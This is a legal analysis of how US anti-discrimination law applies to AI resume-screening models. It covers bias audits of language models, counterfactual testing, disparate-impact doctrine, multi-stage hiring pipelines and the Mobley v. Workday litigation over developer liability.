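Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They matched 24,024 pairs of candidates to real entry-level job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and one distinctively white, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone screen. GPT-3.5 answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often, close to the 2.1 points by which distinctively Black names lowered human employers' contact rate in a field experiment. Of the 13 newer models,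 nine favored Black names, by as much as 3.01 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues read this as a reversal between generations, but GPT-3.5 was the only model they tested from before 2024.

The paired design shows how often the decision changed with race in each direction, which group rates cannot show. In 953 pairs, GPT-3.5 accepted the white candidate and rejected the otherwise identical Black one, and in 443 pairs it did the opposite. The group gap reflects only the difference, 510 pairs, so it misses nearly half of the Black candidates who did worse than their white counterparts. The assumption that nobody benefits from being Black was false for this model. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest preference for Black names, gave the two candidates different decisions in 3,643 pairs, and the published figures imply that it favored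 the white candidate in about 1,460 of them. An individual could therefore have good counterfactual evidence against a system whose overall figures favor their group.

Some of those reversals may have been caused by the particular name used or by arbitrary sensitivity to small changes in the text, so an individual would need the control copies to show that race was responsible. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing only the name raised or lowered résumé scores, with no consistent direction for any group. It describes this as an arbitrary harm that disparate-impact tests would not detect. An applicant who lost points this way was treated unfairly, but a court might not find racial discrimination if white applicants lost points just as often.

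Another recent audit still found disparities. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but the name, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive words differed. Five models, each told to act as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, estimated a salary. On average they gave the male version 0.98% to 2.82% more, depending on the model and role. Differences by race were less consistent.

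Part of the pay gap came from the wording, because the female versions used words such as "understanding" and the male versions words such as "technical". Keita and colleagues used 300 résumés to separate the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. Male descriptive wording raised the pay estimate in every case they tested, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only some. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

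The same model can appear biased in opposite directions on different tasks. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini picked women slightly more often than men. In the salary study, when acting as a recruiter, it estimated salaries that averaged $899 higher for the male version of a résumé. An employer could truthfully say that its model favors women for interviews, even though the same model suggests lower pay for them.

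The wording of the job posting can also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that postings written in assertive, stereotypically masculine language lowered female candidates' scores, and that postings with coded exclusionary language lowered non-white candidates' scores. The effect came mainly from labels that stated the candidate's group outright. Few real résumés include such labels, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

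At the other extreme, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no bias across four models after changing the names on 210 résumés for 14 job roles. The sample was small compared with An's or Gao's, so a gap of one or two percentage points would be hard to detect. The result is still evidence against the idea that every language model marks down Black-sounding names by a large amount.

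A court probably won't infer much from any of these audits about a different product. An audit of a general-purpose model compares groups of invented candidates, and the employer may use another model with its own instructions and score cutoff. At most, the audits make it plausible that a name affected an applicant's score, which may help at the start of a lawsuit.

### What a counterfactual test can miss

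Keita and colleagues cite research showing that names convey education, income and citizenship as well as race. If the model scores a distinctively Black name below a common white one, the employer can argue that the model was responding to social class. An expert can reduce this problem by choosing names associated with different races but similar backgrounds, though the match will never be perfect.

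Results also shift with the instructions. In one study that Keita and colleagues review, acceptance rates changed across 820 versions of the prompt. In another, simple instructions not to discriminate failed once the prompts included realistic details about the job, and the models favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. Audits of the same version of a model can also contradict each other. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of one release of ChatGPT 3.5, one that found extensive racial and gender bias and one that found none. The audits by An and Gao also disagree about GPT-3.5, which scored women higher in the first and gave men a yes more often in the second.

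The expert therefore needs the employer's actual prompt and the version of the model that made the decision. An applicant rejected in 2023 by a system built on GPT-3.5 would learn little from a test of GPT-5.4-mini, which showed no significant difference by race or sex. By the time the applicant can demand access, the developer may have updated or retired the model, so the applicant's lawyer should ask both companies as soon as possible to preserve it. If it no longer exists, the employer's stored inputs and scores may still allow a statistical comparison of similar applicants, but that comparison has the same problems as other group evidence.

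Rerunning the model also shows only what the model did. If a recruiter made the final decision, the employer may say the score did not matter. A University of Washington experiment gives a reason to doubt that answer. In it, 528 people chose between job candidates. They showed little racial bias without suggestions, but when a simulated AI system gave biased recommendations, they mirrored its bias. The applicant would still need evidence that this recruiter relied on the score.

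The most serious limitation of a test that changes only the name is that other parts of a résumé can also signal race. Even without the name, language models can often infer a person's ethnicity from the languages they list and their sex from their hobbies. A model might ignore names and still deduct points for a historically Black college, a professional association or a ZIP code. The test would then produce identical scores, which the employer could present as proof that race made no difference.

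An expert can change these details too, but each change makes the comparison harder to defend. An employer learns little about ability from a ZIP code, but a college or an association may reflect real training. Keita and colleagues acknowledge that some of the affiliations in their own résumés could count as professional experience. If the expert changes everything that correlates with race, the copy will describe a different person, and the employer can say that the person in the copy was better qualified.

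The certificate example shows the limit of this method, because a copy with a white-sounding name and no certificate will also fail. To challenge the gap, the applicant would have to argue that the certificate should not count, which requires a disparate-impact claim.

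## Can a claim succeed when no single step in the system can be shown to be biased?

In a disparate-impact claim, the applicant could challenge the certificate without showing that the model treated anyone differently because of race. But under Title VII, the applicant has to show a gap between groups and identify the practice that caused it. That is difficult when the gap comes from a model with millions of internal settings or from several programs working in sequence.

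### The three steps

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, the June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the steps Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, though it reads each strictly in employers' favor. The plaintiff must show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice" that causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that would produce a smaller disparity.

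In the certificate example, the applicant would show that the model's reliance on the certificate produced the selection rates of 40% and 30%. The employer might reply with evidence that certificate holders do the job better. The applicant could then propose a short skills test that predicts performance just as well and that Black and white applicants pass at similar rates.

### The four-fifths rule

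Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, their guidelines' term for disparate impact (EEOC, 2024). The résumé model's impact ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. To reach 0.80, the model would have had to advance 1,600 Black applicants instead of 1,500.

A difference smaller than the rule requires can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. If an employer screened 20 people from each group and advanced eight white and six Black applicants, the ratio would also be 0.75, but one more Black applicant would raise it to 0.875. The guidelines allow agencies to look at a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

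The rule guides agencies but does not bind courts, which tend to rely more on statistical significance. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, that typically means a less than 5% probability that chance produced the gap. The guidelines also do not cover employers' duties under the age discrimination statute or the federal disability law that preceded the ADA.

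The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Title VII does not mention the four-fifths rule, so a plaintiff could still sue over the same gap.

### From Watson to the 1991 Act

The requirement to identify a practice comes from a case about human judgment. Clara Watson, a Black bank teller in Texas, applied for four promotions and lost each one to a white colleague. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on its supervisors' opinions. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that disparate-impact claims could cover subjective decisions like these. Otherwise, an employer could have avoided *Griggs* by replacing its tests with managers' impressions.

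Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, worried that employers would adopt quotas to protect themselves from such claims. She therefore wrote that the plaintiff must isolate the specific practice responsible for a disparity. She acknowledged that this could be difficult, especially when an employer mixes subjective judgment with standardized rules.

A Supreme Court majority adopted O'Connor's requirement a year later in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio*. Alaskan salmon canneries employed mostly nonwhite workers in unskilled jobs on the cannery line and mostly white workers in better-paid jobs elsewhere. The Court ruled that comparing the two workforces proved little, because a shortage of qualified nonwhite applicants might explain the gap in the skilled jobs, and most cannery workers had not sought the unskilled jobs outside the canneries. The workers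 also objected to nepotism, separate hiring channels and a preference for rehiring former staff. The Court held that they had to show the effect of each practice they challenged, because an employer should not be liable for "the myriad of innocent causes" that can unbalance a workforce.

Congress kept that requirement in 1991 but added an exception. If the plaintiff shows that the elements of an employer's decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. Congress also limited the legislative history courts may use on this point to a short interpretive memorandum, which says that "functionally-integrated" parts of the same test can count as one practice. Its example is from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, supposedly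 as a measure of strength. Together, the requirements excluded about 41% of American women and almost no men.

The exception applies only to Title VII claims. In *Smith v. City of Jackson*, the Court held that *Wards Cove* still governs age claims because Congress did not amend the age discrimination statute in the same way. An older applicant who challenges a whole hiring process therefore cannot rely on the exception, and has more reason to name the particular software that caused the rejection.

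### One neural network

A neural network scores a résumé through a long series of calculations, using millions or billions of learned weights. No single weight represents "certificate" or "ZIP code", and changing one usually has almost no effect on the score. Plaintiffs could not win if the law required them to find the biased weight.

A claim probably does not fail just because no single step can be shown to be biased. The applicant can name the model itself as the challenged practice, just as the workers in *Griggs* challenged the aptitude tests without showing which questions caused the gap. A neural network also fits well with the description of functionally integrated parts in the interpretive memorandum for the Civil Rights Act of 1991, since its weights work together to produce one score.

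The employer might reply that an expert can separate the effects of the model's inputs by removing one at a time and retraining the model. This test can be misleading when several inputs carry the same information. Suppose the model uses an applicant's ZIP code and high school, and both reveal the neighborhood. If the expert removes only one, the model relies more on the other, and the racial gap stays the same. The gap closes only when the expert removes both.

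If a court considered each input separately and asked whether the gap would have existed without it, the court would conclude that neither input caused the gap, although together they caused all of it. The better question is whether the model caused the gap. Plaintiffs have brought few such cases, so courts have rarely had the chance to say whether they agree.

The employer could also argue that the model only reflects real differences in training or experience, which the employer did not create. The Supreme Court rejected a version of this argument in *Griggs*. Duke Power had not created the unequal schools that left fewer Black workers with diplomas, but its diploma requirement still caused the exclusion. An employer that relies on differences in qualifications therefore has to show that those qualifications matter for the job.

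### Several models in a row

Many employers use more than one program. Suppose a smaller employer receives 200 applications from each group. One model checks whether résumés meet the basic requirements, another compares them with the job description, and a third scores recorded interviews. The overall selection rates are again 40% and 30%.

| Stage | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
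|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirements | 160 of 200 | 144 of 200 | 0.90 | 1.9 |
| Job match | 128 of 160 | 104 of 144 | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| Interview score | 80 of 128 | 60 of 104 | 0.92 | 0.7 |
| Whole process | 80 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.75 | 2.1 |

Every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, and none has a gap as large as two standard deviations, the low end of the range at which the Supreme Court doubts that chance explains a disparity. The process as a whole fails both tests. An applicant would therefore have a case, though a narrow one, only if she could challenge the whole process instead of having to prove a disparity at a particular stage.

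The inseparable-process exception was designed for this situation, but software may make it harder to use. When a committee of managers discusses candidates, nobody can say afterward how much each manager's opinion counted. A chain of models can record who passed at every stage, so the employer can argue that the stages are easy to separate. The plaintiff has a better argument if the employer did not keep those records, or if one model's output feeds into the next. For example, a program that misreads certain résumé formats may reject nobody, and the harm may appear only when a later model scores the garbled text.

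With more data, the applicant might not need the exception. If the employer had screened 5,000 people from each group and each group's pass rates had stayed the same, the gaps at the three stages would be about 9, 8 and 4 standard deviations, and the applicant could challenge each stage separately. A plaintiff should therefore first request several years of records from every stage, provided that the software did not change much in that time.

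### A ranking that recruiters may ignore

Some products rank applicants from best to worst match without rejecting anyone, and a recruiter decides whom to call. An employer that uses one can argue that the recruiter's choices caused the disparity.

The applicant can answer with evidence of what recruiters do. If they call the top 140 people on the list and never look further, the ranking works as a cutoff, whatever the employer's policy says. If they read every résumé and call people from all parts of the list, the ranking may have had no effect, in which case the applicant has named the wrong practice.

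Most cases probably fall somewhere in between. In those cases, an expert could use the software's page breaks to test whether an applicant's position on the list affects recruiters' decisions. Suppose each page shows 25 applicants. The people ranked 25th and 26th have almost the same score, but a recruiter has to click to see the 26th. If recruiters call the 25th person much more often across many job openings, position must affect the decision, because the two applicants are otherwise so similar.

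*Watson* gives the applicant another option, because an employer's decision to leave the final choice to its recruiters can also be an employment practice. If recruiters use the ranking in ways that nobody can reconstruct, the applicant can ask the court to treat the ranking and the recruiters' judgment as one process. The University of Washington experiment, in which people mirrored a biased AI system's recommendations, supports the claim that the two are hard to separate.

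### Wal-Mart and the missing policy

Discretion was a bigger obstacle for the plaintiffs in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011). They wanted to represent about 1.5 million women who had worked for Wal-Mart, which let local managers make most pay and promotion decisions. Women held about 70% of the hourly jobs in its stores but only about a third of the management jobs.

The Supreme Court decided, five to four, that the women had too little in common to sue as a class. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that leaving decisions to local managers was "a policy against having uniform employment practices". He accepted that discretion can support a disparate-impact claim, as *Watson* had held, but concluded that the women had not shown that thousands of managers used their discretion in a common way. By contrast, he wrote, a biased test that an employer gave to everyone would raise a common question.

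*Dukes* was about class actions, so it does not prevent one woman from challenging her own manager's decisions. It matters here because an AI screening model looks much more like Scalia's biased test than like Wal-Mart's managers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action and called the company's AI recommendation system a "unified policy."

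### Are models easier to challenge than people?

Kim and Eisler argue in their September 2026 essay that models are easier to challenge. They think scholars have been wrong to assume that civil rights law needs rewriting for algorithms, and they give three reasons.

The first property is consistency. A model applies the same criteria to every applicant, which makes a disparity easier to measure, whereas a manager may judge identical résumés differently depending on the time of day or the order they arrive in. The second is replicability, which makes a counterfactual test possible. The third, which Kim and Eisler call flatness, is that a model has one set of inputs and one set of weights, without the mixture of explicit rules, mood, workplace culture and unconscious bias that shapes a person's decision. The plaintiff can therefore point to the model as the particular practice, even if nobody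 understands how it works inside, because the first step of the claim concerns only its results.

The argument is strong for a single model that one employer uses in the same way for everyone, but weaker for the systems many employers buy. Kim and Eisler acknowledge that an applicant usually cannot tell which program did what in a chain of screening, parsing and scoring. Even if each model in the chain treats applicants uniformly, the process as a whole does not.

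The consistency of a disparity also depends on how each employer sets up the product. Suppose 200 employers buy the same scoring model. White applicants average 70 points and Black applicants 67, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. An employer with a cutoff of 60 would advance 84% of white and 76% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. A cutoff of 75 would advance 31% and 21%, a ratio of 0.69, and a cutoff of 90 would advance 2.3% and 1.1%, a ratio of 0.47.

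The first employer satisfies the four-fifths rule and the other two do not, even though all three use the same model and have the same three-point gap. A rejected applicant who sues one employer can measure that employer's results and ignore the others. But a claim on behalf of applicants to all 200 employers would have to rely on something the employers share, such as the gap in scores before anyone applies a cutoff.

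Employers can often change much more than the cutoff. They may choose which skills count, add questions that disqualify people automatically, or write the instructions for a language model. If these choices differ enough, the employers are using different practices built on the same software, which makes them more like Wal-Mart's managers. Even so, each employer's settings are usually on record, so an expert can group employers with similar settings and test each group, which nobody could have done with the managers' reasoning.

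Kim and Eisler argue that few lawsuits succeed because applicants lack information. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own result, not each group's. The essay proposes letting testers submit fictitious applications and sue over what they find, as they already can in housing. It also proposes requiring employers to report outcomes by race and sex, and giving regulators the right to audit aggregate results without seeing source code. Nachbar also thinks the law can hold algorithms accountable without making them transparent, though he is more doubtful that unequal outcomes should carry much weight.

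### Is an accurate prediction enough of a justification?

The opposing view focuses on the employer's defense. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Pauline Kim called disparate-impact doctrine, as courts usually apply it, "a poor fit" for data-driven decisions. Employers normally defend a test by showing that its scores correlate with job performance. Kim was concerned that employers using machine-learning models could nearly always do this, because the models are built by searching for correlations. If a correlation is enough, the defense is close to automatic.

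The EEOC's guidelines let an employer justify a test with data showing that its scores predict, or significantly correlate with, important elements of job performance. Such data don't explain why the scores predict performance. Kim and Eisler argue that an employer that cannot explain its model will struggle to justify it, but an employer with a good validation study might not have to explain it.

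The study still has to measure the right thing. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), an expert had compared employees' test scores with supervisors' opinions of which workers did the job better. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors had used. A model trained to predict vague performance ratings has the same weakness, however accurately it predicts them.

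Under the guidelines, evidence that justifies using a test as a pass-or-fail screen may not justify using it to rank people. An employer might be able to show that applicants who score 75 do better on the job than those who score 50, but not that applicants who score 91 do better than those who score 90. An employer that calls people strictly in order of score needs to show both.

### Equally accurate models with smaller gaps

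Even if the employer justifies its model, the applicant can propose a less discriminatory alternative. When a person makes the decision, the alternative is usually a different procedure, because nobody can redesign how a manager thinks. Developers can change a model itself, and Kim and Eisler list several routine changes, such as removing an input that correlates with race, training on more representative data or using a simpler model.

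They rely on *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black, Pauline Kim and others, which argues that alternatives will often exist because a prediction problem typically has many equally good solutions, a fact known as model multiplicity. Pauline Kim's two articles are therefore closer to Kim and Eisler than the phrase "a poor fit" suggests, because the step she now finds most promising favors plaintiffs.

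The fairer model imagined earlier, which advances 38% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, could be such an alternative. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 people in each group could do the job well.

| | Résumé model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants advanced | 2,000 (40%) | 1,900 (38%) |
| Black applicants advanced | 1,500 (30%) | 1,750 (35%) |
| Capable white applicants rejected | 500 | 550 |
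| Capable Black applicants rejected | 800 | 675 |
| Unsuitable applicants advanced | 800 | 875 |
| Total mistakes | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Both models are right about 79% of the applicants, but they make mistakes about different people. Overall accuracy treats every mistake as equally serious, which few employers do. The alternative advances 75 more unsuitable people, and an employer that finds interviews expensive or bad hires dangerous might object.

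The standard for comparing alternatives therefore matters. Under the EEOC's guidelines, the test is whether two procedures are "substantially equally valid". In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court required an alternative to be "equally effective" and treated its cost as a drawback. In 1991 Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*, but O'Connor's opinion in *Watson* had already said that cost was relevant. A plaintiff would be safest with an alternative that matches the employer's model both in overall accuracy and in how often it makes the mistakes the employer cares most about.

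Finding a fairer alternative model requires access to the training data and enough recorded outcomes. The plaintiff's expert also has to test the alternative on applicants whose data was not used to build either model, because a search through thousands of candidate models will turn up some that look fair on old data by luck. The developer can usually do this much more cheaply than a rejected applicant.

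Employers may worry that choosing a model because of its racial results is itself discrimination. Nachbar suggests treating a change of model as two decisions, dropping the old model and adopting its replacement. The law applies differently to each, and he thinks this gives companies considerable freedom to drop a model that produces large disparities, as long as they do not simply adjust the replacement until the racial totals balance.

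### A balanced final result is no defense

The claim so far depends on a disparity in the group's results, but *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) protects individuals even when the group does well overall. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut state agency were working provisionally as supervisors and failed the written test required to keep the job permanently. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates, a ratio of 0.68.

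The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates who had passed than of the white candidates who had passed. Overall, it promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. Connecticut argued that a process with this result could not have discriminated against Black employees.

The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Brennan wrote that Title VII's main concern is "the protection of the individual employee", so a fair result for the group did not compensate the people excluded by an unjustified test. Justice Powell, who wrote *McCleskey* five years later, dissented. He thought that if a plaintiff uses the group's results to prove a claim, the employer should be able to use them in its defense.

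*Teal* also limits the significance of the guidelines' "bottom line" policy, under which federal agencies usually do not examine the parts of a process that shows no adverse impact as a whole. The policy concerns how agencies use their resources and does not prevent a rejected applicant from suing.

Suppose the employer with the résumé model hires 200 of the 2,000 white applicants it advances and 200 of the 1,500 Black applicants. Both groups get the same number of jobs, but the 3,500 Black applicants whom the model rejected can still challenge it under *Teal*. But *Teal* probably does not extend to the inputs of a single score. If the model deducts points for Black-sounding names but gives Black applicants as many points back through other inputs, it may advance both groups at the same rate. Treating the model as one practice then hurts an applicant who lost a place because of their name,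 since they can't identify a practice with a disparate impact. They would need a disparate-treatment claim, which requires proof of discriminatory purpose.

### Disability claims without group statistics

The ADA makes a claim easier for a person whose group has no measurable disadvantage. It forbids employers to use tests or other selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, "an individual with a disability" unless they show that the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Because the provision also covers criteria that screen out a class of disabled people, a plaintiff can rely on what happened to one person.

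Disabilities differ so much that statistics for disabled people as a group would often be useless. A speech-scoring model might mark down people who stammer without affecting people who use wheelchairs, and the average for all disabled applicants could look normal.

Suppose the résumé model deducts points for long gaps in employment, and an applicant who spent two years in cancer treatment misses the cutoff. If the applicant's condition qualifies as a disability, they could have a claim even if the model advances disabled and nondisabled applicants at the same rate and nobody else lost a place for the same reason. The applicant would still have to be qualified for the job and show that the gap caused the rejection, which a counterfactual test could do by rerunning the résumé without the gap. The employer would then have to justify penalizing the gap and consider whether a reasonable accommodation,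 such as having a person review the application, would have let the applicant show that they could do the work.

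## Can the developer be sued, or only the company that used the model?

Duke Power lost *Griggs* over aptitude tests it had bought from publishers, and nobody had sued the publishers. An employer that screens applicants with another company's model is likewise responsible for the practices it chooses. A rejected applicant may still want to sue the developer, because it can change the model and may have screened the same person for dozens of employers. Whether the applicant can sue the developer depends on the wording of each statute.

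### Whom the statutes cover

Title VII and the age and disability statutes apply to employers with at least 15 employees (20 for age claims) and to employment agencies. A developer that sells hiring software is not an employer or an employment agency in the ordinary sense, but Congress defined "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. An agent here is a party to whom an employer has delegated one of its functions, such as deciding which applicants to reject.

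The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers creditors, roughly those who regularly extend credit or take part in decisions about it, so a company that only sells scores to a bank may fall outside it. Section 1981 doesn't specify who can be sued, and many courts have allowed claims against outsiders who interfere with a contract, but the plaintiff must prove discriminatory purpose. The Fair Housing Act has the broadest wording, and plaintiffs have used it against companies that screen tenants.

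### Mobley's first complaint

The main test of the agent route is *Mobley v. Workday*. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes hiring software, but none of the employers that used it. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that he says matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

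Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to the employment law blog Law and the Workplace (2024), he had not said whether the tools applied the employer's criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a combination. Lin allowed him to refile and add the theory that Workday was an agent. The EEOC then filed a brief supporting him, arguing that Workday could be an employment agency, an agent or an "indirect employer", a company that controls someone's access to a job with another employer (JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024)).

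### Why Workday could be an agent

In July 2024, Judge Lin ruled on the new complaint in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (Lin, 2024). She held that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that they delegated the job of rejecting and advancing applicants to its software. At that stage, she had to accept his factual allegations as true.

Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers responsible for their agents' actions and does not let anyone sue the agents. Lin addressed this argument even though Workday raised it too late. The statutes forbid employers to discriminate and define employers to include their agents, so on a plain reading the ban covers the agents themselves. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had already held outside organizations liable when an employer handed them one of its traditional functions. In one case,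 a pension administrator had used mortality tables that led to higher payments to men.

The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Lin, had refused to hold individual supervisors liable as agents. It reasoned that Congress had exempted small employers, so it was very unlikely to have meant to make individual employees liable, and that employers facing liability would stop their own supervisors from discriminating. Neither reason fits a large software company that its customers do not closely control.

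At the hearing, Lin asked Workday about a vendor that builds its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, then sells it to employers who don't know this. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that without agent liability, nobody would be liable in that case.

She also refused to treat software differently from people. An outside firm hired by an employer to read résumés by hand would have to obey the discrimination laws as the employer's agent, and she thought it would be startling if the firm could escape them by automating the work.

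Lin limited who counts as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and filter out everyone over 40, the company that sold the spreadsheet is not its agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider is not an agent either when an employer uses its service to send rejections. Workday differed because its tools allegedly rejected some applicants and recommended others.

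### Why it was not an employment agency

Lin rejected the EEOC's argument that Workday could be an employment agency. The statutes define an agency as someone who regularly undertakes to "procure" employees for an employer, and she read "procure" to mean find. Mobley had found the jobs himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and reached Workday's platform only after deciding to apply. She gave him no further chance to amend this theory and did not need to decide whether Workday was an indirect employer.

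The employment-agency route may better suit a tool like Workday's Fetch, acquired with HiredScore in 2024, which suggests people to recruiters for open jobs. That is much closer to finding workers than scoring a résumé is. But a plaintiff who proved that a developer was an employment agency might still have to prove intent. Workday had argued that the statutes do not allow disparate-impact claims against agencies, and Lin left the question open.

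### Impact without figures, and no claim of intent

Mobley's disparate-impact claim survived even though he had no selection rates for any group and relied on his own record of rejections. Lin compared that record to a hundred qualified people like him all failing to get a job with one employer, and she thought it more striking because the companies that rejected him were in many industries and had only Workday in common. Together with his allegations about biased training data and overnight rejections, the record made it plausible that the software had a disparate impact.

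That reasoning is sound for a complaint but would be weak at trial. A Workday witness testified that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, which draws on the plaintiffs' filing and a Reuters report. At that average rate of about one offer per 13 applications, a person would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers from 100 applications. At a 2% offer rate, the chance would be about 13%, and people who send 100 applications probably have worse odds than most. The rejections alone therefore cannot show whether the cause was a biased model or strong competition.

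Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally. Mobley argued that the company knew about the effects of its tools, but Lin replied that awareness is not enough to show intent, a distinction the Supreme Court also drew in *Feeney*. She said Mobley could ask to restore these claims if Workday's records revealed evidence of discriminatory intent.

### The age collective

The age discrimination statute lets workers sue together in a collective action, which each person has to join individually. In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective of applicants aged 40 and over. The test at this stage was lenient, and approval mainly allowed people to be notified of the case.

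Workday argued that there was no common policy to challenge because its customers decided whether to switch on its AI features. In response, Lin limited who could be part of the collective. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), an applicant belongs only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the applicant automatically. The Candidate Skills Match feature, for example, compares a résumé with the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. A "low" could count as a denied recommendation, and Lin told the parties to work out whether a "good" did too.

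The collective excludes people whom the software screened using only criteria the employer had chosen. Lin wrote that Workday would be no different from the spreadsheet in that situation.

She also decided that applicants could seek an order stopping the practice without showing that they were qualified or would have been hired. Having to compete on unequal terms was enough of an injury if they intended to apply through Workday again. Their qualifications could still matter to a claim for money. The low probabilities of causation calculated earlier are therefore much less of an obstacle to seeking an order than to seeking money.

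Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin thought the definition of the collective would reduce that number, and that the breadth of the alleged discrimination was no reason to deny notice to the people affected.

### Can a rejected applicant bring an age claim?

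This depends on whether a job applicant can bring a disparate impact claim under the age statute. Its impact provision prohibits practices that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities "or otherwise adversely affect his status as an ...". Two federal appeals courts, with all their judges sitting, have held that the last phrase limits the provision to people who already work for the employer. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit ruled against a 49-year-old applicant for a sales job. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), the Seventh Circuit ruled against a 58-year-old lawyer who had applied for a job open to people with no more than seven years' experience.

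Those decisions do not bind courts in California. Lin sided with applicants in a footnote in 2024, and again in March 2026 when Workday raised the point properly. Workday relied on Congress's failed attempts to amend the statute to cover applicants, but Lin noted that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments, according to HR Dive. She also held that earlier rulings in applicants' favor survived the end of *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

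In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing thought news coverage had exaggerated the March order, which mostly let the case continue. But the issue could decide the whole age claim. Workday asked to appeal it immediately to the Ninth Circuit, and Lin refused in July 2026 because an immediate appeal would not advance the case, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Law360's list of developments in the case. For now, two people rejected by the same software on the same day could get different answers if one sued in San Francisco and the other in Chicago.

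### Direct liability in California

California offers a more secure route. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), the plaintiffs had job offers that depended on passing a medical screening, which the employers had outsourced to U.S. Healthworks. Its questionnaire asked about conditions such as menstrual problems, cancer and mental illness, whether or not they were relevant to the job. Kristina Raines refused to answer a question about her last period and lost her offer.

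The California Supreme Court held that the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act allows a suit against a business that acts as an employer's agent if the business has at least five employees and carries out activities that the Act regulates. The agent is liable for its own conduct. The court did not decide whether the employer's degree of control over the agent's actions matters.

If a developer is directly liable, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that each employer also broke the law. Mobley had first sued Workday under another part of the California Act, for helping its customers discriminate. Lin dismissed that claim in 2024 because Mobley had not identified any employer that discriminated, or shown that Workday knew of any discrimination. By June 2026, Mobley and three other plaintiffs were suing Workday directly as an agent. Workday argued that its liability still depended on its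 customers' liability. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the Duane Morris lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that Lin relied on *Raines* to reject this argument.

Workday also objected that California law should not protect applicants in other states. Lin held that the law could apply because the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday built and ran its tools from its California headquarters. If other judges agree, people anywhere in the country may be able to use California law to sue a California-based developer that screened them.

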